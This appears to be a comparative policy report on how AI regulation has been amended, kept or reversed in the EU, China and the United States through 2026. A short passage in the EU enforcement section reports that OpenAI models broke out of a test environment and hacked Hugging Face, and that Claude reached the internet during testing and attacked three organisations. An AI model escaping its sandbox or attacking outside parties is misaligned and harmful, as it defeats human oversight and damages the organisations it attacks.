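The regulation does not change the four tiers, the list of high-risk uses, the eight original bans or the duties on general-purpose models. Hiring software will still have to meet essentially the same requirements, and its provider will still assess it before sale. Fazlioglu (2026), in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, also found the Act's structure and risk-based approach intact, although she considered many of the amendments significant.

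Parliament and the Council also kept, in a weaker form, two duties that the Commission had proposed to remove. The Commission wanted to replace firms' duty to train their staff with a task for governments, and to stop requiring providers to publicly register systems that they had themselves assessed as exempt from the high-risk rules.

It is harder to say whether the goals changed. In the preamble, the EU repeats the original aims and promises the same level of protection, but the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) says the changes weaken human rights protections and give greater priority to companies' interests. The postponements do temporarily favour companies over job applicants. But when goals change in Hall's sense, the instruments normally change too, and most of those stayed the same.

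### Changing the Act without a new statute

The Commission can change parts of the Act by itself through delegated acts. It can add a use to Annex III if the use falls within one of the eight areas listed there and is at least as risky as the existing uses. Education is one of those areas, so the Commission could add a new kind of exam software. Companion chatbots don't clearly fit any of the eight, so classifying them as high-risk would probably take a new statute. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk and change the 10²⁵ threshold for general-purpose models.

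A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission's original powers last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless either institution opposes renewal. Opponents therefore need a majority to stop an update, whereas ordinary legislation needs a majority to pass. This reduces the risk of drift, but only for the details that legislators chose to delegate.

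The 2026 regulation expanded these powers. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, and it can then limit the Act's duties for the AI systems concerned. These technical decisions could change more for manufacturers than the postponement did.

The Act also requires the Commission to review the bans and the high-risk list every year, consider wider changes by August 2028, and evaluate the whole Act by August 2029. The postponement has made the wider review due in 2028 less useful, because the Annex III duties will have applied for only eight months and the duties for AI in products will be just starting. The Commission can recommend changes after a review, but nobody is obliged to adopt them.

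For general-purpose models, much of the practical detail is in a code of practice that providers can choose to sign and that can change without a vote in Parliament. Until 2026, the Commission could give such a code general validity across the EU by a formal act. The amendment removed that power, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. A provider that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

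### What a full amendment requires

Anything else needs the full legislative procedure. Only the Commission can propose a law. Parliament must then approve it by a majority of the votes cast, at least at first reading, and the Council must approve it with the support of 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four states that together have more than 35% of the population can block it.

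The omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, about a fifth of the time the original Act had taken. But the deadline of 2 August gave it an unusual advantage. Without an agreement, duties would have begun before the standards and many of the national authorities were ready, so even people who disliked the compromise had a reason to accept it.

Reopening a law is also risky for whoever proposes it, because Parliament and the Council can add amendments. The Commission proposed changing the AI Act and one aviation law, but the regulation that passed also changed the machinery law and contained a new ban. A summary of the European Parliament's research briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations. A government that is fairly happy with the Act may prefer not to reopen it, because it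 cannot know which of its favourite provisions would survive.

The Act could last even if no firm spends anything on compliance, partly because neither side wants to renegotiate it, though both find it unsatisfactory.

Support also shrank, from 89% of the members who took part in the March vote on Parliament's negotiating position to 65% in the June vote on the final text. Abstentions rose from 23 to 174. Only 57 members voted against the final text, but the drop in support suggests that a more ambitious amendment would have had less room to lose votes.

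### Reopened, or only postponed

The events of 2026 can be read as evidence that the Act was easy to reopen. The EU had presented it as a landmark, but the Commission proposed changing it sixteen months after publication. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the public policy scholar Philip Haynes calls the omnibus the first major revision to how the Act is implemented. On this reading, the EU was not locked in, because it could add a ban, move an industry to another law and enlarge a regulator's powers within eight months.

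The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) interprets the same events differently in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus missed the chance to fix this. In her view, the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly gave the EU more time.

Other critics thought the changes went much too far. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported the complaint that Europe was caving in to Big Tech, and EDF noted both diplomatic pressure and pressure from technology companies. Digital-rights groups and trade unions opposed loosening the rules, while industry wanted them loosened further and sooner. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) found both camps unhappy with the EU's wider deregulation drive, which included the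 omnibus.

Raposo's description of the changes as "cosmetic" is mostly right for the high-risk rules, since a provider of hiring software will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. But it understates the effect of the ban, the move of machinery and the AI Office's new powers, which all change what somebody has to do or whom they answer to. Systems that go on sale during the delay may also never have to comply with the high-risk rules.

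On either reading, we can't learn much from the postponement about whether rules become harder to change once they apply, because the postponed duties did not yet apply. The bans had applied since February 2025, and legislators added to them without removing any. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and legislators did not change them. This is what we would expect if rules become harder to change once they apply, but there were other good reasons not to change those duties: they were newer, affected fewer companies and did not depend on the late standards. The duty to train staff is a counterexample, because legislators weakened it after it had applied for well over a year.

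### The first enforcement cases

The rules on general-purpose models are more likely to have become hard to change, because the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider.

A test came almost at once. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission said it was also asking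 how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet fined a provider under these rules.

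The Act is hard to apply to these incidents because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both happened during tests. The Commission might argue that a company whose model escapes has failed to assess its risks properly, wherever the escape took place, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far.

Either outcome would affect how hard the rules are to change. If the Commission wins, providers will probably hire people to secure and document their internal tests, and the AI Office will learn how to inspect them. These are the set-up costs and learning effects that Pierson described, and they would give both providers and the AI Office something to lose if a new system replaced this one. If the Commission loses, the Act will have a gap where the most alarming incidents have occurred, and pressure to amend it will grow. Some members of Parliament have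 already proposed adding rules on liability.

For now, there is little enforcement to adapt to. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Axel Voss, a German conservative member of Parliament, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. The requests have presumably made two companies write long replies, but that is much less work than rebuilding how they test their models.

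### What would decide between the readings

If the Annex III duties begin on 2 December 2027 in their present form, Raposo will have been right that the EU mostly gained time in 2026. If the EU shortens the list of high-risk uses or replaces assessment by providers before then, the omnibus will look more like the start of a real revision. An amendment that took as long as the omnibus would have to be proposed by about April 2027 to become law in time.

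A second postponement would settle less, because it would only confirm that the EU can keep moving dates, which nobody doubts.

Even a major revision before December 2027 would not refute the view that rules become harder to change with use, because the Annex III duties would not yet have applied. The view can only be tested later, perhaps after the evaluation due in August 2029, when firms will have been paying to comply with those duties for over a year and a half. If the Commission then proposes a different instrument and Parliament and the Council adopt it, the view will be hard to defend. If they reject it because firms and authorities have already spent too much on the existing system, that would be good evidence of lock-in.

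## China's step-by-step rules and its turn towards a general AI law

The EU started with one large statute and then had to reopen it. Since 2021, China's regulators have instead written a short rule for each new use of AI as it spread, and the government is still working on a general law. Legal 500 describes this as a "small-incision" approach. Supporters of this approach argue that narrow rules are easier to correct than a general law and so keep more options open.

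### Five steps from news feeds to a national statute

Each of the first four rules borrowed procedures from earlier ones and added duties for a newer technology or problem. The fifth step put AI into a national statute.

| Rule | In force | Took over | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Filings and security assessments from internet rules | Registry of algorithms; users' right to turn off personalised recommendations |
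| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Registry and security assessments | Labels on synthetic content; duties for firms that supply the technology |
| Generative AI (interim measures) | August 2023 | Registry, security assessments and labels | Duties on training data; complaint procedures; power to block foreign services |
| Content labelling | September 2025 | Labels | Standard format for visible labels and for hidden ones in a file's metadata; checks by platforms |
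| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | No specific procedure | A basis in national statute for later AI rules |

The deep synthesis rules, like the generative AI measures, use the registry that regulators created for news feeds.

The labelling rules have changed more. In 2023, a company that made face-swapping videos had to mark them as synthetic. Since September 2025, it has also had to follow a mandatory national standard, and the platforms that distribute the videos have had to check the metadata for a hidden label.

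The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law was a late addition. Officials first consulted the public on amending the law in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The bill contained nothing about AI when the legislature's Standing Committee, which passes most laws between the full annual sessions, first discussed it in September 2025. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reports that the AI article appeared in the second draft, after suggestions from lawmakers and the public. The committee passed the bill on 28 October, about seven weeks after the first reading. The article commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening ethics and safety supervision, but gives companies no detailed duties.

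### How the generative AI draft changed in three months

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 10 July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called this "an unusually quick turnaround". In between, companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and research institutes tied to the industry ministry commented on the draft. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the two versions and thought this feedback explained several of the changes.

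| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for "the public", with no definition | Research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must "take effective measures to improve" its quality |
| Illegal output | Providers must prevent it from recurring within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it |
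| Security assessment | All public services | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations | None in the measures themselves |
| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other agencies |

The regulators also dropped a duty to check users' real identities, according to Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services*. But a few changes broadened the rules. The final text covers foreign services that people in China can use, and it extends the duty to uphold "core socialist values" to users.

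The change to the training data rule probably mattered most. No company can guarantee the accuracy of everything it collects from the internet, so the April wording would have put almost every provider in breach. Removing the fines mattered much less, because the maximum was about $14,000 and regulators can still punish providers under older laws such as the Cybersecurity Law.

This was a large change to make in ninety days, judged on the scale of settings, instruments, goals and enforcers. The regulators removed whole instruments, such as the profiling ban, and gave the industry and science ministries a role in promoting AI. But no company had yet had to comply with the draft, so the episode, like the EU's postponement, is weak evidence of how easily regulators can change a rule that already applies.

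By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to offer services to the public.

### Do small incisions keep options open?

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends the step-by-step method in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He argues that AI's uses differ so much across industries that a general law written too early would be vague. In his view, narrow rules can deal with urgent problems first, and court cases and local laws then give national legislators experience to draw on. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) similarly describes local AI legislation as exploratory work for national safety rules.

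The interim measures are also easier to change because they are departmental rules, which ministries can rewrite without a vote in the legislature. Because each rule is narrow, regulators can change one without reopening the others. In 2025, for example, they set new labelling requirements and left the generative AI measures in place. In the EU, by contrast, postponing some of the AI Act's duties gave legislators a chance to add a ban and move machinery to another law.

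Regulators have used this freedom mainly to add rules. In 2026 they introduced ethics reviews and limits on AI companions, and they have also consulted on rules for digital humans. The "interim" measures are still in force after more than three years. Mahoney and Thelen described this kind of change, in which new rules are added alongside old ones, as layering. However, ministries that can rewrite their own rules need it less than legislators who face many vetoes.

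Three features have remained through every addition: the CAC's lead, the filing system and the control of content. The filing system's persistence is the easiest to explain, because several sets of rules refer to the same registry and regulators who wanted to replace it would have to rewrite those rules together. Dai Xin, a legal scholar at Peking University, tells Legal Daily that China benefits from being able to reuse tools that regulators developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. However, each reuse also makes a tool harder to replace.

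The system has also grown. The law firm Haldanes describes two separate filings, one for certain algorithms and another for generative AI services. A company launching a popular chatbot may have to make both filings, pass a security assessment and label its output. Chinese companies have complained of duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026).

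Making narrow rules one at a time therefore seems to have kept the details of Chinese AI regulation flexible, while the shared procedures became more entrenched. Calling those procedures locked in would go too far, because no public evidence shows that the difficulty of switching has stopped officials from replacing them. The CAC may have kept them because it still wants the filings, which give it information and authority.

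Enforcement is also fairly recent, so many firms may have had little reason until lately to spend heavily on compliance. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* dates the first publicly disclosed penalties under the generative AI measures to mid-2025, almost two years after the measures took effect. The CAC's Shanghai branch had ordered several services offline and found that three companies had restored theirs without approval or adequate safeguards. The CAC's national campaign of April 2026 and the public complaints platform it opened that June should give companies stronger reasons to comply.

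### What departmental rules cannot settle

Rules that ministries can change easily also carry less weight in court. In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Zhong, 2026), the lawyer Zeng Lin explains that judges can use the interim measures to decide how much care a company should have taken, but not as the direct basis for deciding whether training a model on somebody's drawings infringed copyright. Zeng expects that settling that question will require changes to copyright law and guidance from the courts.

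The courts have already filled some of the gaps. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes, ranging from cloned voices to false statements by chatbots. In CCTV News' *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026), the legal scholar Shen Weixing said that the opinion makes liability depend on fault and generally protects developers of free, open-source AI. The opinion also covers accidents involving cars with driver assistance, where the driver, the manufacturer and the seller may share the damages according to their responsibility. If a court can't determine each party's share, the three split the damages equally.

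The opinion reduces the need for a general law, because companies and victims now have some guidance on who pays. Drafters of such a law would also have one more set of rules to adopt, amend or override.

### The general law in official plans

Morrison Foerster's *China* reported that the legislative plan the State Council published in May 2023 listed a draft AI Law. The 2024 plan listed it again. In 2025 the State Council no longer planned to submit a draft and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI".

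Observers disagreed about what this meant. Caixin Global described a strategic shift away from a single law, which had stalled, towards AI provisions in other laws. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who had led the drafting of a scholars' proposal for an AI Law, thought the government was as committed to a general law as before and was coordinating it with more specialised ones. In Geopolitechs's translation, she argues that changes to legislative plans are normal, giving the example of the Stamp Tax Law, which passed even though earlier plans had not listed it every year.

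The Cybersecurity Law supports Zhang's point about plans. NPC Observer records it as a backup item in the legislature's annual plans for 2012 and 2014, with no listing for 2013, and the Standing Committee adopted it in November 2016. A gap in the plans is therefore weak evidence that the government has given up on a law. The Personal Information Protection Law is a less encouraging precedent. Scholars finished a draft in 2005, but the effort stalled for years. According to DigiChina, the law that took effect in 2021 contained little of their text because technology and law had changed so much. This makes a scholars' draft weak evidence of what a law will contain.

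The general AI law returned to the State Council's plan in May 2026. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, along with separate rules on data, computing power and algorithms. The Standing Committee was more cautious in its own plan, published the same day. It told the relevant bodies to research and draft AI legislation promptly and said it would discuss the legislation "as appropriate", nearly the same wording as in 2025.

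Two officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, have since repeated the aim. Jiang Yi, its spokesman, said on 31 July that the commission would speed up the legislative process for the AI Law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

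The latest confirmed stage is still research and drafting. The government has not published a draft. People's Daily's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026) listed ten bills for the Standing Committee's August session, none of them an AI law. Wang's statement gave no date for submitting an AI bill.

### Consolidate the rules or change their direction

Chinese scholars disagree about what the law should do. Zhi mostly wants to consolidate existing rules. He would move algorithm filing, transparency duties and security assessments from departmental rules into higher-level law when the time is right, and fill gaps in the rules on data ownership and liability. Companies would go through much the same procedures as now.

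Dai would focus on an overall framework that sets out which values everyone in the industry must consider, who decides each kind of question, and by what procedure. Such a framework could confirm the CAC's lead or divide its powers, depending on how legislators filled it in.

Others want to change direction but disagree about how. The model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Zhi's own institution, would require licences for a "negative list" of AI activities. It would also require developers of foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, to obtain a yearly report from a mostly external body. In 2025, a group of legislators led by Quan Heng proposed four tiers of risk much like the EU's, from prohibited practices to low-risk systems. Geopolitechs would be "genuinely surprised" if China adopted a framework like the AI Act.

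Two university proposals give more weight to the burden on companies. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a scholars' draft by Zhang and Yang, would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases and would specify when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. In October 2026, scholars at Zhejiang University published a draft meant to reduce duplicated compliance work and pre-launch procedures. If legislators followed it, the general law could shrink the filing system that the step-by-step rules built.

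Consolidating China's AI rules into a general law could make the framework harder to revise, even if the law left companies' duties unchanged. Ministries can rewrite the filing rules themselves today, but once those rules are in a statute, changing them would take a vote in the legislature. Supporters of consolidation rarely discuss this drawback.

### Signs of a new path in a published draft

When the government publishes a draft, the following would be good evidence of a real change:

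- **A different lead regulator.** This could be a new AI agency or an existing one such as the industry ministry. A coordinating committee would matter less if the CAC kept the filings and assessments.
- **A different approval process.** Permits for high-risk development would be a clear tightening. Letting popular chatbots launch first and register later would be an equally clear loosening.
- **A different test for who is covered.** The strictest procedures now depend largely on whether a service could influence public opinion. A law based on the risk of injury or discrimination could put heavier duties on hiring software that a company uses internally, which the generative AI measures exempt.
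- **Narrower content duties.** Companies would no longer have to keep politically unwelcome material out of their models' output, or would have to do so only for certain services. This would be a change of goal as well as of instrument.
- **Repeal of the earlier rules.** A general law that leaves the existing rules in force would mostly add another layer, unless its own provisions override them.

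A promise to encourage innovation, even one in the law's title, would be much weaker evidence, because the 2023 measures already put "equal emphasis on development and security" and the CAC still required filings.

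## How far United States AI policy has been reversed, and what survived

AI policy should be especially easy to reverse in the United States, because so much of it comes from executive orders. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, and federal policy has changed direction more than once since then. Yet several parts of the earlier framework survived. Congress still has not passed a general AI law.

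### From safety reports to lawsuits against states

Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to make companies tell the government about their most powerful models and their safety test results. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Trump revoked the order and three days later signed a replacement directing officials to review everything agencies had done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

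At the end of 2025 the administration began a campaign against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces it from Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can override state law. An executive order binds federal officials, not state legislatures, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress.

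Fear of cyberattacks pushed the administration towards more oversight of developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces this to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump then ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models' cyber capabilities. The administration had scrapped developers' duty to report safety tests less than a year and a half before 12 June, when it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from public use.

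Trump's statements about AI have been hard to reconcile. In September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In early November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. About two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

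The goal of federal policy has therefore shifted at least twice, from safety to removing barriers and then partly back towards security. But nearly all the policies have been executive actions, which the next president could also undo.

### What outlived the 2023 order

Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it, and some US AI policy never depended on Biden's order. The standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI risk framework in January 2023, nine months before the order, because Congress had asked for one in a 2020 law. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but did not tell it to withdraw the framework. Companies had little to gain from abolishing the framework, and some had a reason to keep it because Colorado's 2024 AI law offered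 a legal defence to firms that followed it.

The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST to test models, survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its work shifted towards national security and foreign competitors' models. This resembles what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, since the new government found a different use for testers it already employed. It also fits Leicht's advice that safety advocates should build up such institutes between policy windows. But no statute established CAISI. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, so another secretary could presumably close it.

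In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office confirmed that federal agencies would also keep their chief AI officers, their public lists of AI uses, and a duty to test systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The lists began under an order from Trump's first term, which must have made them easier to keep.

The policies that survived were mostly ones the government could use itself or companies were free to ignore. The requirement that developers report their tests disappeared. It had existed for little over a year, and the Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a rule requiring regular reports, so few companies can have spent much on complying.

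### What California, New York and Illinois require

The states have passed the main American rules on powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on its capabilities and intended uses before releasing it. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a model causes serious harm, the developer must tell the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

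New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes much the same duties but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The state's Department of Financial Services can add some detail by regulation. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that adds independent audits.

These laws require fairly little. Bullock, who supports keeping SB 53 light, notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a minimal framework that describes its practices only in general terms. In Illinois, companies will hire and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. A company that has written one short document has invested little in the rule that requires it, so the set-up costs that Pierson described are probably small here.

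The similarity of the laws may do more to preserve them. A framework written for California needs only small changes for New York, so companies find it more convenient to keep the framework as more states copy the law. According to Bullock, a draft bill in Congress also took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. The first state law has therefore influenced what a national law might say, although no president or Congress adopted it.

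### The Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 law was much more demanding. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, education or medical treatment. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) says developers had to disclose information and reduce risks. Employers who used such systems needed a risk management programme, impact assessments and yearly reviews, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

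Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators tried to rewrite it in a special session in August 2025, could not agree, and delayed it to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law denied people equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had never before intervened against a state AI law.

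Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines. A magistrate judge then ordered that nobody would face penalties until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Governor Jared Polis made that ruling unnecessary on 14 May by signing a replacement law based mainly on notices, which EPIC said removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The new law is due to take effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

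The lawsuit does not fully explain the change, since legislators had been trying to soften the law for a year before xAI sued. Colorado first changed the law's start date and then replaced much of the law itself, which went further than the EU's changes to its high-risk rules. But as in the EU, nobody had yet had to comply, so California's SB 53 will be a better test of whether rules become harder to change once they are in use.

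### Five attempts to override state laws

Only Congress can override state AI laws across the board. Its members have made several attempts, each asking for less than the first.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House version of Trump's tax bill, May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 |
| Second attempt, November 2025 | Block on enforcing state laws | Republicans left it out of the defence bill |
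| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override of new duties on developers in three areas | No floor vote |
| Lori Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Override of weaker laws only | Waiting for the new Congress |

The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium makes it look less popular than it was. The Senate had tied it to broadband funds, and its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, had agreed with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to cut it to five years and spare laws that protect children and artists, according to eWeek's *Trump’s 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Might Only Prevent State AI Laws*. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal, and after it collapsed even Cruz voted for removal. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the five-year version would have blocked,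 according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that supporters tried again that November. After that attempt also failed, Trump signed the December order.

Unlike the moratorium, the 2026 proposals would set federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft in June. It would have required safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points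 out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

Bullock thought the draft had the best federal safety rules yet proposed but would do more harm than good, because courts would probably read its preemption of state law broadly. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because federal law already controlled slaughterhouses, and the sales ban worked as an order to them. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by training their models differently.

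The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, is narrower. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, auditing and incident reporting. A new official in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model for up to 90 days at a time, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The new official could raise the computing threshold, but the summary does not mention lowering it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, covering them might take another act of Congress.

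In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state could require 24 hours but not 15 days. Many comparisons would be harder. A state might have stricter audit rules but weaker reporting rules, and someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

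### Why a three-year freeze might not end

A sunset clause changes who benefits when Congress cannot agree. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 1/2 chance of accepting a given change to preemption, so the chance that all three accept it is 1/8. If preemption has no end date, it has a 7/8 chance of surviving, because its opponents need all three to repeal it. If it expires after three years, its chance of surviving falls to 1/8, because its supporters need all three to renew it.

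Critics object that temporary freezes tend to get renewed, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is a good precedent. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* that he drew on that act when he floated the idea of an AI moratorium in 2024. The act stopped states from taxing internet access for three years, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016 as part of a customs bill. The Senate's Byrd rule, which keeps unrelated matter out of budget bills, also began as a temporary measure and became permanent in 1990, according to the institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

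Some temporary laws are harder to renew. Roll Call reports that political objections have held up a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A few examples can't show how often renewal succeeds, but they suggest that 1/8 is too low when an industry wants the renewal and can attach it to a bill that has to pass.

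Three years is also long enough for companies and states to adapt to the freeze in ways that make it harder to end. Companies would organise their compliance around the federal rules, and state officials who might have enforced state laws would move to other work. The sunset clause would legally allow states to regulate again, but going back to fifty legislatures would be more difficult and expensive than it is now, and companies would have a stronger reason to lobby for an extension.

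Bullock also worries that without state AI laws, which have been much easier to pass than federal ones, the country could be left with its 2026 rules indefinitely, even if better models made stricter rules necessary. Floor preemption would largely avoid this problem because states could keep tightening their rules. The FRONTIER Act would not avoid it, and its summary gives no end date for the preemption.

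### How AI became a partisan issue

Democrats and Republicans once cooperated on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for regulation from both parties, even for some kinds that might have been expected to divide them. Neither party was closely identified with the issue yet, so sponsors could attach a bill to whichever policy field looked least contentious, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". For example, a rule on insurance algorithms could be treated as a technical question about pricing rather than as part of a fight over race.

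Bipartisan agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from general principles to stricter rules. The Justice Department's case against Colorado, which turned a law on hiring and lending software into a dispute about diversity, looks like an example. The evidence for the earlier agreement has limits, because only about 2% of the legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part, and the case studies covered only bills that passed, which are more likely to have had support from both parties.

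Views on preemption also do not follow party lines neatly. Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter" in June, and the presidents of two labour unions also rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Polis, who signed the weaker Colorado law, is a Democrat.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). From January they will run the committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many bills on AI and data centres. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party cannot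 wait until the 2028 election to pass them.

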